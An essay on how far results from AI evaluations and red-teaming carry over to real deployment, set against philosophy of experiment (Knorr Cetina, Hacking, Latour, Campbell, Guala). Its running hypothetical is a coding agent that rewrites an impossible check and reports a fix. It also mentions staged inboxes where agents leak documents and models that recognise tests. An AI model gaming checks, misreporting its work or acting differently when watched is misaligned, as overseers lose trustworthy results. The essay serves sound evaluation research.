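# The external validity of AI evaluations and red-teaming

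## Tests of AI systems and the claims made from them

The external validity of a test is the extent to which its result holds outside the test. Psychologists have argued about it for decades, and AI has made it a practical matter for companies and governments. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test new AI models before public release, as do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). They use the results to draw conclusions about how the models will behave after release. Testers write the prompts, supply the tools and set the time limit, but no one has that control after release, when millions of people bring their own requests and some connect the model to software its developer has never seen.

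### Evaluation, red-teaming and elicitation

An evaluation is a planned test of an AI system that yields a score, a rate or a judgement. For example, testers might give a model fifty capture-the-flag exercises (security training puzzles in which the solver must find hidden information on a practice computer) and count the ones it solves.

Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs or situations that make a system misbehave. A chemist on a red team might spend a week rewording a request for a forbidden recipe, first as a student's question, then as a scene from a novel, until the model gives the recipe or time runs out. The chemist can follow up whatever looks promising, which a fixed list of questions does not allow. But the outcome depends heavily on the search, so a team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific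 survey guided by over 100 experts, the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can all change what a red team finds.

Capability elicitation is the use of prompting, tools, extra computation or fine-tuning (further training on additional data) to get the best performance a model can give. Suppose the model above solved ten of the fifty exercises when testers only pasted in the instructions, and twenty-five when they also gave it a command line and five attempts at each exercise. The model is the same, but the testers have changed the treatment, which usually includes a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. According to the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the gains from elicitation can be comparable to those from a five- to twentyfold increase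 in the computing power used for training.

Testers may be looking for a capability or a propensity. A capability is what a system can do under some treatment, and a propensity is what it tends to do in given circumstances. A system that breaks into a practice computer on request shows a capability. If it breaks into a computer that nobody mentioned in order to finish another task, that is evidence of a propensity. Deployment means use by real users or inside a real organisation, with real consequences, so a developer's own staff can deploy a model months before its customers do.

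### Who relies on the results

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies and governments base their decisions about releasing models partly on evaluations. Outsiders mostly see the results in a system card, a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. The card includes only a selection of the results. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI and its outside testers agree on which excerpts from the testers' reports to print, and OpenAI has the final say over the card's content.

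The tests also have a legal use in the European Union. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a voluntary code from July 2025 that providers of general-purpose models can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI; xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers the most advanced models and focuses on four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. Signatories commit to evaluating their models for these risks and to going ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. They report to the EU's AI Office how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation, include at least five random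 samples of inputs and outputs, and explain their assumptions about how people will use the model.

The chapter also requires external validity: signatories' evaluations must be good enough to serve as a "proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". A signatory may show this by, for example, documenting the test environment, its variety and how it differs from the real world. This is a sensible start, but a list of differences does not show which ones matter. A provider can record that no human supervised the agent during the test without establishing whether supervision would have changed the result.

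### Four claims from one result

A hypothetical example helps show what people want to learn from a test result. Suppose testers give a coding agent (a model with a scaffold that lets it read, write and run software) a copy of a software project and ask it to fix a bug. An automatic check in the project is failing, and the testers have made sure that no honest repair can make it pass. The agent can report this, or it can rewrite the check so that it passes and say the bug is fixed. The testers run the task 400 times. In a randomly chosen half of the runs, they add a sentence to the instructions saying that the product ships in an hour. The agent rewrites the check in 36 of the 200 runs with the sentence (18%) and in 8 of the 200 runs without it (4%).

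The weakest conclusion is the capability claim, that the system can do this. Any one of the 36 runs establishes it, at least for this model with this scaffold. If the agent had never touched the check in 400 runs, that would not have shown it was unable to, because a different prompt might have brought out the behavior.

The circumstance claim is that the system will do X in circumstance C, always or with some frequency. The 18% figure directly supports this claim if C means exactly what the testers set up: this scaffold, this project, an impossible check and that one sentence. The support weakens as the description of C gets looser. A summary such as "under time pressure" also covers an engineer's irritable message at the end of a two-hour session, which the testers never tried.

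The next claim, the rate claim, is that the system does X at rate r in use. Supporting it requires knowing how often real users give the agent a check that it cannot honestly satisfy, how often they mention a deadline, and what the agent does in all the situations that the test left out. In a footnote to *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, GovAI researcher Alan Chan writes that one must know both the range of conditions the model will meet and how its behaviour under those conditions would differ from its behaviour in the test. The 400 runs provide no information about the first and only a little about the second.

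The last claim, the consequence claim, is that using the system has consequence Y, for example that more faulty software reaches customers. This depends on people as much as on the agent. A reviewer may catch the rewritten check, and a tired programmer without an agent might have rewritten it too. Running the agent alone therefore doesn't test the consequence claim. Studies of uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it, test part of the claim by comparing the two groups.

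In practice, confusion arises because the same number can be presented as any of the four kinds of claim. "The agent cheats 18% of the time" is a natural way to report the invented test, and most readers would take it for a rate claim, but the test supports only a narrow circumstance claim.

The same division appears in the EU Code's rules on elicitation, which require signatories to match both the skill of the people who might misuse the model and the expected context of use, such as the model's scaffold and tools. A test matched to the most capable plausible attacker is evidence about the model's capability, but its score is a poor estimate of what ordinary customers will see. A test that copies the ordinary product is better evidence for that, and testers can run both.

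### Internal, construct and external validity

Researchers classify the ways a test can go wrong by the kind of validity they undermine. A test has internal validity if its result was caused, within the test, by what the tester says caused it. The invented test has strong internal validity, because the testers can say that the sentence about the deadline caused the gap of 14 percentage points between the two groups. They chose at random which runs got the sentence, so nothing else differs systematically between the groups, and the gap is too large to be luck (a 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 20 points).

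Construct validity is whether a test measures the property it is named after. If the testers publish their result as "concealed cheating", they have to rule out innocent explanations, such as that the agent thought the check was a mistake, corrected it and told the user. The name would fit if they read the records of all 44 runs in which the agent rewrote the check and found that, in every final message, the agent claimed a repair without mentioning the rewrite.

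It is harder to tell what a score measures when testers use it to assess a capability, because nobody observes a capability directly. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, contrasts performance with capability using the example of a system that solves mazes. Its success rate rises if testers add easy mazes. The size of the largest maze it can reliably solve should stay the same, but testers have to infer that size from many results, which requires a good idea of what makes a maze hard.

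External validity is whether a result holds for systems, inputs, settings and times other than those tested. This adapts a standard social science definition by Shadish and colleagues, in which external validity is whether a causal relationship holds over variations in persons, settings, treatments and outcomes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies that definition to AI. Burden identifies two cases for AI systems. The first is a change of subject. An intelligence test that works well on humans doesn't measure a dog's intelligence, because the dog cannot read, and an exam written for people may fail on a language model in some less obvious way. The second is a change of situation, from the laboratory to use.

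The invented test can lack external validity even if its internal and construct validity are intact. Suppose one company uses the agent in a scaffold that does not let it edit checks, nearly all of the failing checks have honest repairs, and a colleague reads every change. The share of jobs with a rewritten check could be close to zero there. At another company, the agent works through the night on hundreds of tasks and nobody reads anything, so the share might be well above 18%. The 400 runs provide no way to distinguish between the two companies. The 95% interval around the 18%, from about 13% to 23%, covers only random variation among runs of this same test. Ten thousand more runs would shrink the interval to almost nothing, but they would not show how often the agent rewrites checks at either company.

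A common reason that test results don't hold in real use is that the test limits how many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) an agent can use. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites an analysis of cybersecurity evaluations in which performance kept rising with the token budget up to 50 million tokens, with each multiplication of the budget adding about the same amount. A test with a smaller budget can accurately measure what an agent does within that budget, but its score will be too low for an attacker who can pay for more. Tests of propensity, or what a model tends to do, also need staged scenarios realistic enough to stand in for real ones. According to the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), if a model recognises the staging and acts on it, its behaviour in the test could stop being a guide to its behaviour in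 real situations.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of behaviours such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, and found that none had high external validity. Three of the authors separately scored each study on construct validity, external validity and whether it covered the full scope of the behaviour, and the majority decided each rating. The scores are judgements, and the studies concern systems available up to mid-2025, so they do not settle how good the newest tests are. But Uuk and colleagues also give a reason to expect external validity to remain low for the most dangerous behaviours, which is that responsible researchers may never be able to stage realistic enough conditions to test them. Low external validity in that case is a limit on the evidence and does not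 show that the danger is absent.

### Does a result reach deployment by itself?

Burden argues that evaluation is for prediction. Anyone who declares a system fit for its purpose is predicting, at least implicitly, that it will perform acceptably on new tasks. People therefore routinely infer performance in deployment from test results, and the open question is what justifies that inference.

One view is that a good enough test supports claims about deployment by itself. If testers draw their tasks from real use, run them in the scaffold that customers have and collect a large sample, the result should carry over to deployment much as a well-run poll carries over to the electorate. The rival view is that every inference from a test result to a target claim, meaning the statement about deployment that somebody wants the result to support, needs an equivalence argument. This is a separate case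 that test and deployment are alike in whatever the target claim depends on. On this view, a realistic test still needs such an argument, but its designers have made part of it in advance by building in the likenesses that they think matter.

The way conversations work supports the second answer. What a user types next depends on the user's own choices, the model's last reply, the interface and the task. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) concludes that records of past conversations cannot by themselves identify the process that will produce future ones. Even a perfect random sample of last month's requests supports claims about next month's only on the assumption that both arise in the same way. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar point about automated driving, where recorded data is plentiful. It argues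 that evaluations in that field fail when the measurement does not preserve the assumptions that connect an observation to a claim. It proposes an "evaluation contract", a written statement of the conditions under which the evidence supports the claim. Salaudeen and colleagues, whose validity-centred framework Uuk and colleagues used for their ratings, likewise start from the claim and ask what evidence it needs.

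There are reasons not to make this a universal rule. Test and deployment differ in endless ways, and a critic who may demand an argument about each difference can dismiss any result. A claim about capability seems to need very little argument, since an agent that has broken into a computer has shown that it can. A track record may also be able to replace argument. Chan proposes "prediction evaluations", in which a developer sees one set of test results and then forecasts, yes or no, whether the model will succeed on tasks in a second set that the developer cannot run. Accuracy near 50% would show that the developer does not understand how the model's behaviour generalises. Chan concedes that running more tests might work as well. The forecasts also go only from tests to other tests, so a good record is weak evidence about deployment unless the second set resembles deployment in the relevant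 respects, and that resemblance would still have to be shown.

How closely a test needs to resemble the world may depend on what kind of experiment it is. The sociologist of science Karin Knorr Cetina distinguished experiments that imitate a real process from experiments that manipulate their object to produce an effect, without claiming to imitate anything. The fake software project is the first kind, while a test that gives a model a command line and five attempts at every puzzle seems closer to the second.

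## Knorr Cetina on experiments that imitate and experiments that produce effects

The distinction comes from *The Couch, the Cathedral, and the Laboratory* (1992), an essay in which Knorr Cetina asked what a laboratory adds to science besides a place to run experiments. Methodologists had given nearly all the credit to experiments, in which scientists isolate variables, compare groups, repeat one another's work and use blinding (hiding who receives which treatment) to keep their own expectations from affecting the result. Knorr Cetina had studied molecular geneticists and the physicists at CERN, the European particle physics centre in Geneva, and she thought this account missed what scientists gain by bringing an object into a laboratory. She later revised the argument in *What Is a Laboratory?*, a chapter of her book *Epistemic Cultures* (1999).

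### What scientists in a laboratory need not accept

Scientists in a laboratory can work with an image, an extract or a purified part of an object instead of the object as it naturally occurs. They can also move it from its usual setting into the laboratory and handle it under conditions they choose. If they can make an event happen often enough, they can study it continuously without waiting for it to occur naturally.

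Astronomy is her main example. Astronomers once could observe the sky only when the weather and the season allowed. Then they began to capture starlight on photographic plates, and later on electronic chips, as they did with the light of Halley's comet in 1982. They could then process the recorded light as data on any day and share it with colleagues elsewhere. Astronomy had moved into the laboratory without becoming an experimental science, because astronomers still did not manipulate the objects they studied.

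The 1999 chapter adds a case from medicine in which it is easier to see what is lost in the move. Eighteenth-century doctors examined patients at home, where they had to listen to the patient's whole story, avoid jargon and put up with the opinions of relatives and neighbours. In the Paris clinics that emerged late in the century, doctors could observe patients continually, compare them with one another and, after a death, open the body to look for the lesion. They learned things no bedside doctor could have learned, but they no longer saw the household and the circumstances around an illness, which the bedside doctor had to consider.

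Scientists in different fields do different things with an object once they have it in the laboratory. Knorr Cetina distinguishes three "technologies" of experimentation, which in 1992 she called representation, intervention and signification. In 1999 she renamed the first "correspondence" and the third "representation", so "representation" means different things in the two texts.

### Representation: the sand table and the mock jury

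Knorr Cetina's model for a representation experiment is the war game. From the eighteenth century on, officers built the terrain of a possible battle in a sandbox on legs and fought it with toy armies. The landscape had to match the real ground in all relevant respects, and the toy soldiers had to move as real ones probably would. Computer simulation is the modern equivalent.

Researchers who study how juries decide do something similar with people. They recruit participants, often college students, give them information about a case, perhaps let them hear a mock defendant plead, and ask for a verdict. The participants become performers who are meant to behave in the laboratory as people do in ordinary life. The laboratory may be just a room with a table, some chairs and a one-way mirror, and Knorr Cetina compares it to a storage room for stage props.

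Because these experiments are meant to imitate a real process, researchers try to make the staging resemble that process wherever they think it matters. They also use blind and double-blind designs to avoid influencing the outcome, because a researcher who influences the verdict is no longer watching jurors behave naturally.

A conclusion about real juries therefore depends on how closely the mock trial resembles a real one. Critics of such experiments object that nobody has established all the ways in which the two differ, or how much the differences matter. Knorr Cetina notes in the later text that a student, unlike a toy soldier, may well belong to the population from which courts draw their jurors. Recruiting such people does not answer the critics, because the setting is still artificial (a mock juror cannot send anybody to prison, for example) and researchers poorly understand how that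 affects behaviour.

### Intervention: the cathedral and the gene

Knorr Cetina's example of intervention experiments is the building of cathedrals in Paris, Canterbury, Chartres and Bourges in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. Following a structural analysis by Mark and Clark, she describes how builders noticed wind damage, cracked mortar and faulty buttressing in finished churches and changed the next design. No drawings circulated at the time, so news of the faults must have spread by travel and word of mouth. The builders experimented by altering the object itself and seeing how it held up, not by acting out something that happened elsewhere.

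Her scientific example is DNA hybridisation, a routine way of using one gene to find others like it. Biologists cut double-stranded DNA into fragments with chemicals, separate the fragments by size and clone them on a layer of bacteria. They transfer the resulting spots to a filter and split the DNA into single strands. Then they add a probe, a radioactively labelled single strand from the gene they already have, which binds wherever it meets a similar sequence. They wash off any probe that hasn't bound and lay photographic film over the filter. Dark marks on the film show which spots contain the genes they want.

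In this kind of work, researchers treat the object as material to be processed. Biologists dissolve, heat, freeze, break up and rebreed what they study, and each state is only a stage before the next treatment. A rule against interfering with the object would make no sense, because researchers study it by interfering with it.

Knorr Cetina says less about what replaces that rule. Biologists watch one another's results and exchange specimens and pieces of work between laboratories, much as the cathedral builders exchanged observations. They also depend on trained judgement. When they separate DNA fragments by running them through a gel, the picture is clearest if they stop the run when the fragments reach the middle. They can't predict that moment without knowing the fragments' lengths, which they are running the gel to find out. They could run many trial gels, but they think this takes too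 long and multiplies errors, so they rely on an experienced colleague's sense of what will work.

Knorr Cetina writes that the conclusions from such experiments are "not justified in terms of the equivalence of the experiments to real-world processes". Biologists want to produce or explore a particular effect, and they do not assume that their manipulations correspond to anything in nature.

The hybridisation example shows why this can be reasonable. The biologist concludes that certain spots contain DNA similar to the probe. No organism contains anything like the filter, the radioactive label or the film, but this doesn't weaken the conclusion, because it concerns how the DNA responds to this treatment. The cathedral builders could do without equivalence because their test object was a real church standing in real wind. But a builder who copied a buttress from a small church to a larger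 one was assuming that the two carried the load in similar ways.

### Signification: the couch and the particle detector

In a signification experiment, scientists study signs of events they cannot observe. Knorr Cetina's example from outside the natural sciences is psychoanalysis. Freud had the patient lie on a couch and sat behind it, out of sight, so that his expressions and gestures would not influence what the patient said. The analyst treats the patient's symptoms as signs and works back from them, through events in the patient's life, to the drives that supposedly cause them.

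Particle physicists also work back from signs, with far more equipment. At UA2, the CERN experiment that Knorr Cetina studied, they accelerated protons and antiprotons and smashed them together. The particles from the collision decayed into others, which left traces in layers of detector material. Electronics amplified and digitized the traces, and software reconstructed the particles' paths. The physicists then used statistics to separate the interesting signals, such as candidates for the top quark, from background events that look similar, and put confidence limits around their estimates.

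The object of study thus becomes a set of traces. The safeguards are meant to keep the traces clean and to estimate how often something else could have produced them. The connection between a trace and its cause justifies the conclusion, but it holds only with some probability.

Knorr Cetina compares Freud with CERN because their reasoning shares this form, but she does not judge how reliable each is. Anyone deciding what to believe has to make that judgment. Physicists can estimate how many background events will be mistaken for a top quark, but Freud had no comparable estimate of how often a symptom appears without the drive he suspected behind it.

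### What the account does not license

Knorr Cetina describes how scientists work and does not prescribe which inferences they should accept. This is the main reason her sentence about equivalence does not justify ignoring the difference between a test and the world. Her remark covers the conclusions that biologists draw about effects in the laboratory. If a company inferred from a gene's behaviour on a filter that a treatment would work in patients, it would be making a further claim, about bodies and illnesses that the experiment did not include. Nothing in her essay suggests that the company could make that claim without further evidence.

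She also allows exceptions within biology, and a footnote in the 1992 essay mentions experiments that try to simulate the origin of life. Biologists running these experiments want to know what could have happened on the early Earth, so a reaction that works only under conditions impossible there would be of little use to them. In the later chapter, she says that most sciences mix the technologies. Particle physicists spend most of their effort on reading signs, for example, but may also need to imitate the energy levels of the early universe. Her types describe how scientists mainly treat their objects, and she warns against reading them as essential differences between fields. A single experiment can depart from the habits of its field.

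Representation experiments are designed to correspond to what they represent, so a researcher cannot cite Knorr Cetina to defend an unrealistic mock trial. Her denial of equivalence helps an experiment only if the researcher can show that it is an intervention and that its conclusion is limited to the effect it produces.

### Hacking and Latour

Knorr Cetina took the word "intervene" from the philosopher Ian Hacking, who had contrasted experiments, which intervene, with theories, which represent. She pointed out in a footnote that some experiments represent too. The two largely agree about the experiments that do intervene. Hacking argued in *The creation of phenomena* (1983) that scientists often create the phenomena their theories are about, whereas in the traditional account they discover them in nature. Martínez (2025), in *Leviathan and the Air Pump*, gives as examples the laser and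 Hacking's favourite case, the vacuum that Robert Boyle and his assistant Robert Hooke produced with an air pump in the seventeenth century.

If scientists make their phenomena, they need a way to tell a genuine effect from an artefact, a false result produced by the apparatus. Hacking offered tests for this that do not require the experiment to resemble nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics*, he thought a result gains support when experimenters intervene and see the effect they predicted, and when different instruments give the same result. These tests fill a gap in Knorr Cetina's account, because she explains much less about what intervention experiments rely on than about what they do not.

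But as Martínez explains, Hacking held that researchers in a mature laboratory science adjust their ideas, equipment and methods of data analysis until these fit together, so their theories are true, at most, of the phenomena their instruments produce. This should worry anyone who designs AI tests, because a team can adjust its tasks, scaffold and scoring until the results make sense, and end up with an account that is true of its own test and little else. Comparing two tests that the same team built with the same software would be a weak check, because both could share the same artefact.

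Hacking thought that scientists create some of the things they study, but not all of them. In a passage quoted in *Did Hacking Convert?*, he contrasts his earlier views with those of the sociologist Bruno Latour. He had thought of the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of a metal) as created "in a pure state", but not of electrons as created. On this view, electrons exist before anybody builds the apparatus, but the clean, repeatable effect exists only once the apparatus is built.

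Latour was more interested in what happens when people take a laboratory result outside. Latour (1999), in *Give Me a Laboratory and I Will Raise the World*, a reprint of a 1983 essay, argued that laboratories are built to undo the difference between inside and outside. His example is Louis Pasteur's work on anthrax. Pasteur and his colleagues studied the disease on farms, grew the bacillus in their Paris laboratory, learned to weaken it, and then staged a public trial of the vaccine on a farm in 1881. The vaccine could work on other farms too, if people there followed certain laboratory practices, such as disinfection and careful timing of the injections. Pasteur's allies extended some of the laboratory's conditions to the farms, and the result held where those conditions were maintained.

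An AI developer could likewise try to bring deployment closer to the test by letting customers use an agent only with the scaffold, tools and permissions it was tested with. This would remove some differences, but the developer still could not control what customers ask for. The philosopher of economics Francesco Guala disputes Latour's claim that remaking the world is the only way to make a laboratory result hold elsewhere.

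### Where AI tests fit

Neither of Knorr Cetina's texts discusses tests of AI systems, so applying her scheme to them extends it. Her three freedoms apply easily to these tests. Testers can study a model without the filters that surround it in a product, have it work on a copied software project that no customer owns, and repeat a rare request four hundred times in an afternoon.

A DNA fragment on a filter is a small remnant of an organism, whereas the model in an AI test can be an exact copy of the one that customers will use. This seems to give AI testers an advantage, though a limited one, because the test setting may still differ from real use. The same doubt applies to mock juries, whose participants may be suitable jurors but are not deciding a real case.

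Testers run a representation experiment when they invent a company, fill an inbox with messages between its employees and ask an agent to deal with them. The agent performs in a staged office, and the testers try to keep the messages plausible and avoid hinting at the behaviour they are looking for. Any claim about what the agent would do in a real office depends on how closely the staged one resembles it.

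Non-interference is harder here than in a mock trial, because the testers write everything the agent reads. If the first inbox produces nothing interesting and they rewrite it twenty times, until the agent leaks a confidential document, they are processing the model rather than merely watching it. The leak is still a real effect of the final inbox, but it is weaker evidence about office life than a leak from the first inbox would have been, unless the testers can show that their changes made the scene more realistic.

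Fine-tuning a model to bring out a skill is an intervention. The testers treat the model as material, and each version is a step towards the next. If the final version solves problems that the original could not, they have produced an effect, and they need not claim that any customer would fine-tune the model in the same way. They do face a version of Hacking's problem with artefacts, because a skill that appears after fine-tuning may not have existed before it, whereas electrons existed before anybody isolated the photoelectric effect. Elicitation experiments try to distinguish skills that fine-tuning brought out from skills that it added, but in both cases the model can do the task after fine-tuning.

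Correspondence matters again when someone claims that criminals could do it too. That claim depends on whether criminals can get a version of the model they can fine-tune, and whether they have the training examples, money and expertise. The fine-tuned model's score doesn't measure any of this.

Researchers who try to infer a model's aims from its internal workings treat those workings as signs. The signs can be the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, or recorded activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes a text. Suppose researchers train a detector on activations and it flags 30 out of 1,000 conversations as deceptive. Before interpreting that result, a particle physicist would ask for the background rate, which here is how often the detector flags honest conversations by mistake. If that rate is 3%, then 1,000 entirely honest conversations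 would also produce about 30 flags, so the result is no evidence of deception.

To measure it, the researchers need conversations they know to be honest. They also need conversations they know to be deceptive, to find out how much the detector misses, and they will probably have to stage at least some of these. Their reading of signs then depends on a representation experiment, which raises the usual doubt about whether staged deception resembles the real kind. A researcher who infers a hidden motive from one suspicious sentence in a model's written reasoning, without knowing how often such sentences appear when there is no hidden motive, is closer to the psychoanalyst.

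Red-teaming is mostly intervention, since the team keeps changing its approach until the system misbehaves. A red team that attacks the same product customers use is in something like the cathedral builders' position, because the failures it finds are in the real thing. Developers are also in that position after release, when they watch for faults and correct them in the next model, but by then the faults can harm users.

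Some tests belong to two types at once, and which type matters depends on the claim. The hypothetical coding agent of the previous section rewrote a failing check in 18% of runs when the instructions mentioned a deadline, and in 4% when they did not. If the testers conclude that mentioning a deadline raises the rate for this agent on this task, they are reporting the effect of an intervention, and the fake project need not resemble a real one. They might also conclude that the agent will rewrite checks for programmers in a hurry. That claim treats the same 400 runs as a representation of working life, so it matters whether the project, the deadline and the impossible check are like the ones programmers actually have.

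## How results are carried out of the laboratory

Someone who wants to apply a laboratory result elsewhere, whether to programmers at work or patients at home, needs a reason to think the effect will occur there too. Since the 1950s, psychologists, economists and philosophers of science have proposed several such reasons, mostly for experiments on people and animals.

### Differences that might matter

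The psychologist Donald Campbell introduced the terms "internal validity" and "external validity" in 1957. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963), Campbell and Stanley applied them to research on teaching. They treated external validity as the question of which populations, settings, treatments and measurements an effect extends to, and listed four factors that can limit how far it extends.

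A pretest can make an experiment's results harder to generalize. If pupils fill in a questionnaire about prejudice before they watch a film on the subject, the questionnaire may make them notice a message that other viewers would miss. Selection can have the same effect, because schools that volunteer for an experiment may respond to a new teaching method better than schools that refuse. Pupils may also behave differently because they know they are in an experiment, and those who receive several treatments in a row may carry the effects of one into the next.

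Campbell and Stanley thought the question of external validity was "never completely answerable". They advised repeating successful experiments at other times and under other conditions before relying on them. An effect found in twenty schools is more likely to appear in the next, provided the next school doesn't differ from the twenty in some way that matters.

Campbell and his later co-authors revised the list of things that can vary. The 1979 version, quoted in *Why a Trade-Off?* (Jiménez-Buedo and Miller, 2010), includes persons, settings and times. The standard definition, given earlier, replaces times with treatments and outcomes. A drug that shrinks tumours in hospital patients under sixty may work less well in older patients (persons), in patients at home who skip doses (settings), or as a tablet that dissolves more slowly (treatments). It may also show less benefit if doctors measure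 survival instead of tumour size (outcomes). Like the documentation required under the EU Code, the list doesn't show which differences matter.

### What else the cause needed

In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) use the example of a match and a forest fire to explain why effects vary between places. A match cannot start a fire without oxygen and dry leaves, and lightning can start one without a match. The philosopher J. L. Mackie called such a cause an "inus condition" (an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition). The match is a needed part of one set of conditions that together are enough for a fire, though other sets would also be enough.

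One research example is the cancer drug Endostatin. In the late 1990s, Judah Folkman's team in Boston reported that it shrank tumours by limiting their blood supply. Other respected researchers could not reproduce the effect, even with drugs that Folkman's laboratory had shipped to them. They succeeded only after scientists went to Boston and learned how to make, transport, store and handle the drug, and where, how deep and at what angle to inject it. Even the original team had not fully understood which of these conditions the drug needed.

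A cause needs other conditions to produce its effect, and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright calls these "support factors". An experiment shows that a treatment worked in one place, with the support factors that were present there. Predicting that it will work elsewhere requires knowing what those factors are and whether the new place has them. Researchers can run a perfect randomised trial without finding out what the treatment depended on. If they know the relevant factors and how common each is in the new place, they can sometimes recalculate the effect for that place.

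Cartwright is more optimistic about what she calls capacities. *Against Applicability* (Jones, 2007) explains the idea with a magnet, which has the capacity to attract iron even when something gets in the way. An experiment shields a capacity from interference so that researchers can see it operate. The magnet keeps its capacity outside the laboratory, but whether any iron moves depends on what else is there.

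Shielding an experiment in this way does not always make it a worse guide to the world. Many researchers believe that internal and external validity trade off against each other, but Jiménez-Buedo and Miller conclude that there is no general trade-off. They point out that many researchers also believe a result needs internal validity to have any external validity, because otherwise there is no established effect to extend. The two beliefs are hard to combine, because if internal validity is a precondition, researchers cannot gain external validity by giving it up. A badly controlled study in a real school is not a better guide to other schools just because of where it took place. Particular choices can still reduce external validity, for example if researchers exclude every pupil who often misses class and so learn less about ordinary classes.

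### Sampling situations as well as people

Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who moved from Vienna to Berkeley in the 1930s, thought his colleagues wanted to generalise about both people and situations but sampled only people. They tested many subjects but gave them all the same few tasks, which the experimenter had made up. Brunswik called for "representative design", in which experimenters sample situations as carefully as subjects.

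Brunswik tried this in the 1940s in a study of how people judge size. An experimenter accompanied a student through her daily activities, interrupted her at irregular moments, and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. The objects, distances and lighting were therefore determined by her daily life rather than by the experimenter. If five hundred people instead judged the same box at the same distance, researchers would learn a lot about how people differ but very little about how well anyone judges other objects. The hypothetical coding-agent test described earlier has the same weakness. All 400 runs use the same project and the same impossible check, so by Brunswik's standard the test samples hardly more than one situation.

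To sample situations, researchers need to know which population they want to draw from. A random sample of ordinary moments will contain few emergencies, so it is a poor way to study them. Features also tend to occur together in natural situations, which makes it hard to tell which one a person is responding to. Brunswik accepted this problem because he wanted to know how people cope with their environment as it is, but researchers who want to isolate a cause still have to separate those features.

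Psychologists later argued for decades about whether laboratory tasks were too far removed from everyday life, especially in the study of memory. But a task can resemble everyday life without being a representative sample of it, and resemblance does not always matter. In *External Validity Is More Than Skin Deep*, Berkowitz and Donnerstein (1982) defended laboratory research on aggression by arguing that generalisability depends on what participants take the setting and their own actions to mean, not on how realistic the setting is. For example, someone who believes that pressing a button will hurt a stranger may behave much as they would in a real quarrel, even though the task does not look like one. If this is right, researchers should find out what participants thought they were doing before spending money on making the setting more realistic.

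### Experiments that show what can happen

The psychologist Douglas Mook argued in *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983) that critics often fault experiments for failing to generalise when the researchers never meant to generalise from them. The researchers may instead want to test a theory's prediction about what should happen in the laboratory, or to show that something can happen, even if it rarely does.

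Mook gives the example of Harry Harlow's research on infant monkeys. A popular theory of the time held that infants became attached to their mothers because their mothers fed them. Harlow gave the monkeys a wire "mother" that supplied milk and a cloth one that did not, and they spent their time clinging to the cloth one. No wild monkey has such a choice, but this doesn't matter, because the theory implied that the monkeys would prefer the wire mother and they did not. The experiment did not need to resemble the jungle, just as the gene on a filter in Knorr Cetina's example did not need to resemble an organism.

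Mook also thought that artificiality could sometimes strengthen a generalisation. If people will agree with strangers about something obviously false, one might expect them to agree even more readily with colleagues whose good opinion they need. The argument is reasonable, but it makes a claim about the world outside the laboratory and assumes that the conditions missing from the experiment would strengthen the effect. People might instead be more willing to contradict colleagues, whom they know and trust.

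Mook's defence therefore covers claims that something can happen or that a theory made a false prediction, but not claims about how often the thing happens. *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (Mitchell, 2012) quotes Mook himself as writing that findings are ultimately interesting because they help people understand everyday life.

### Treating the resemblance as a hypothesis

In *Experimental Localism and External Validity*, Guala (2003) wanted to explain how scientists reach conclusions about the outside world without first remaking it. He calls Latour's opposing view "radical localism" and argues that, if it were true, physiologists who test drugs on animals could never find out whether the drugs cure people. That would be disappointing, but it does not show that the view is false. His better argument is that scientists can also change the laboratory to resemble the world.

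In 1986 the economists John Kagel and Dan Levin made a laboratory experiment resemble auctions of oil leases in the Gulf of Mexico. They were studying the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder tends to be whoever has most overestimated the lease's value, and so pays too much. They used the rules of the real auctions, simulated the uncertainty about the leases' value, and recruited professional executives as bidders. The winner's curse, which had allegedly affected the real auctions, appeared in the laboratory too. Economists at Caltech worked in the opposite direction. They tested rules for auctions of mobile phone licences before any such auctions existed, and the real auctions could then follow those rules. This is Latour's method, but the oil-lease study shows that it is not the only one.

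Guala describes the inference from laboratory to target as an analogy. If a virus causes a disease in laboratory animals that resembles a human disease, perhaps it also causes the human disease. Such analogies are easy to find, because any two things are alike in countless ways. To distinguish good ones from bad ones, he borrows the idea of a severe test from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. An experiment severely tests a hypothesis if the hypothesis implies an observation that would be very unlikely were the hypothesis false. Here the hypothesis is that similar causal mechanisms operate in the laboratory and the target, and the observation is that the two match in certain features. The match is strong evidence only if researchers have ruled out other reasons for it.

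Guala also insists that researchers name their target, and experiments on preference reversals show why. In these experiments, many people choose one lottery over another but then put a higher price on the one they rejected. Some economists suspected that such inconsistency would not survive in real markets. Experimenters therefore let people repeat their choices and added arbitrage, so that traders could profit from anyone whose prices were inconsistent. Neither change eliminated the reversals by itself, but the two together nearly did. This is evidence about markets in which people trade often and others exploit their mistakes, but we can infer little from it about the housing market, where many people trade only once or twice in their lives.

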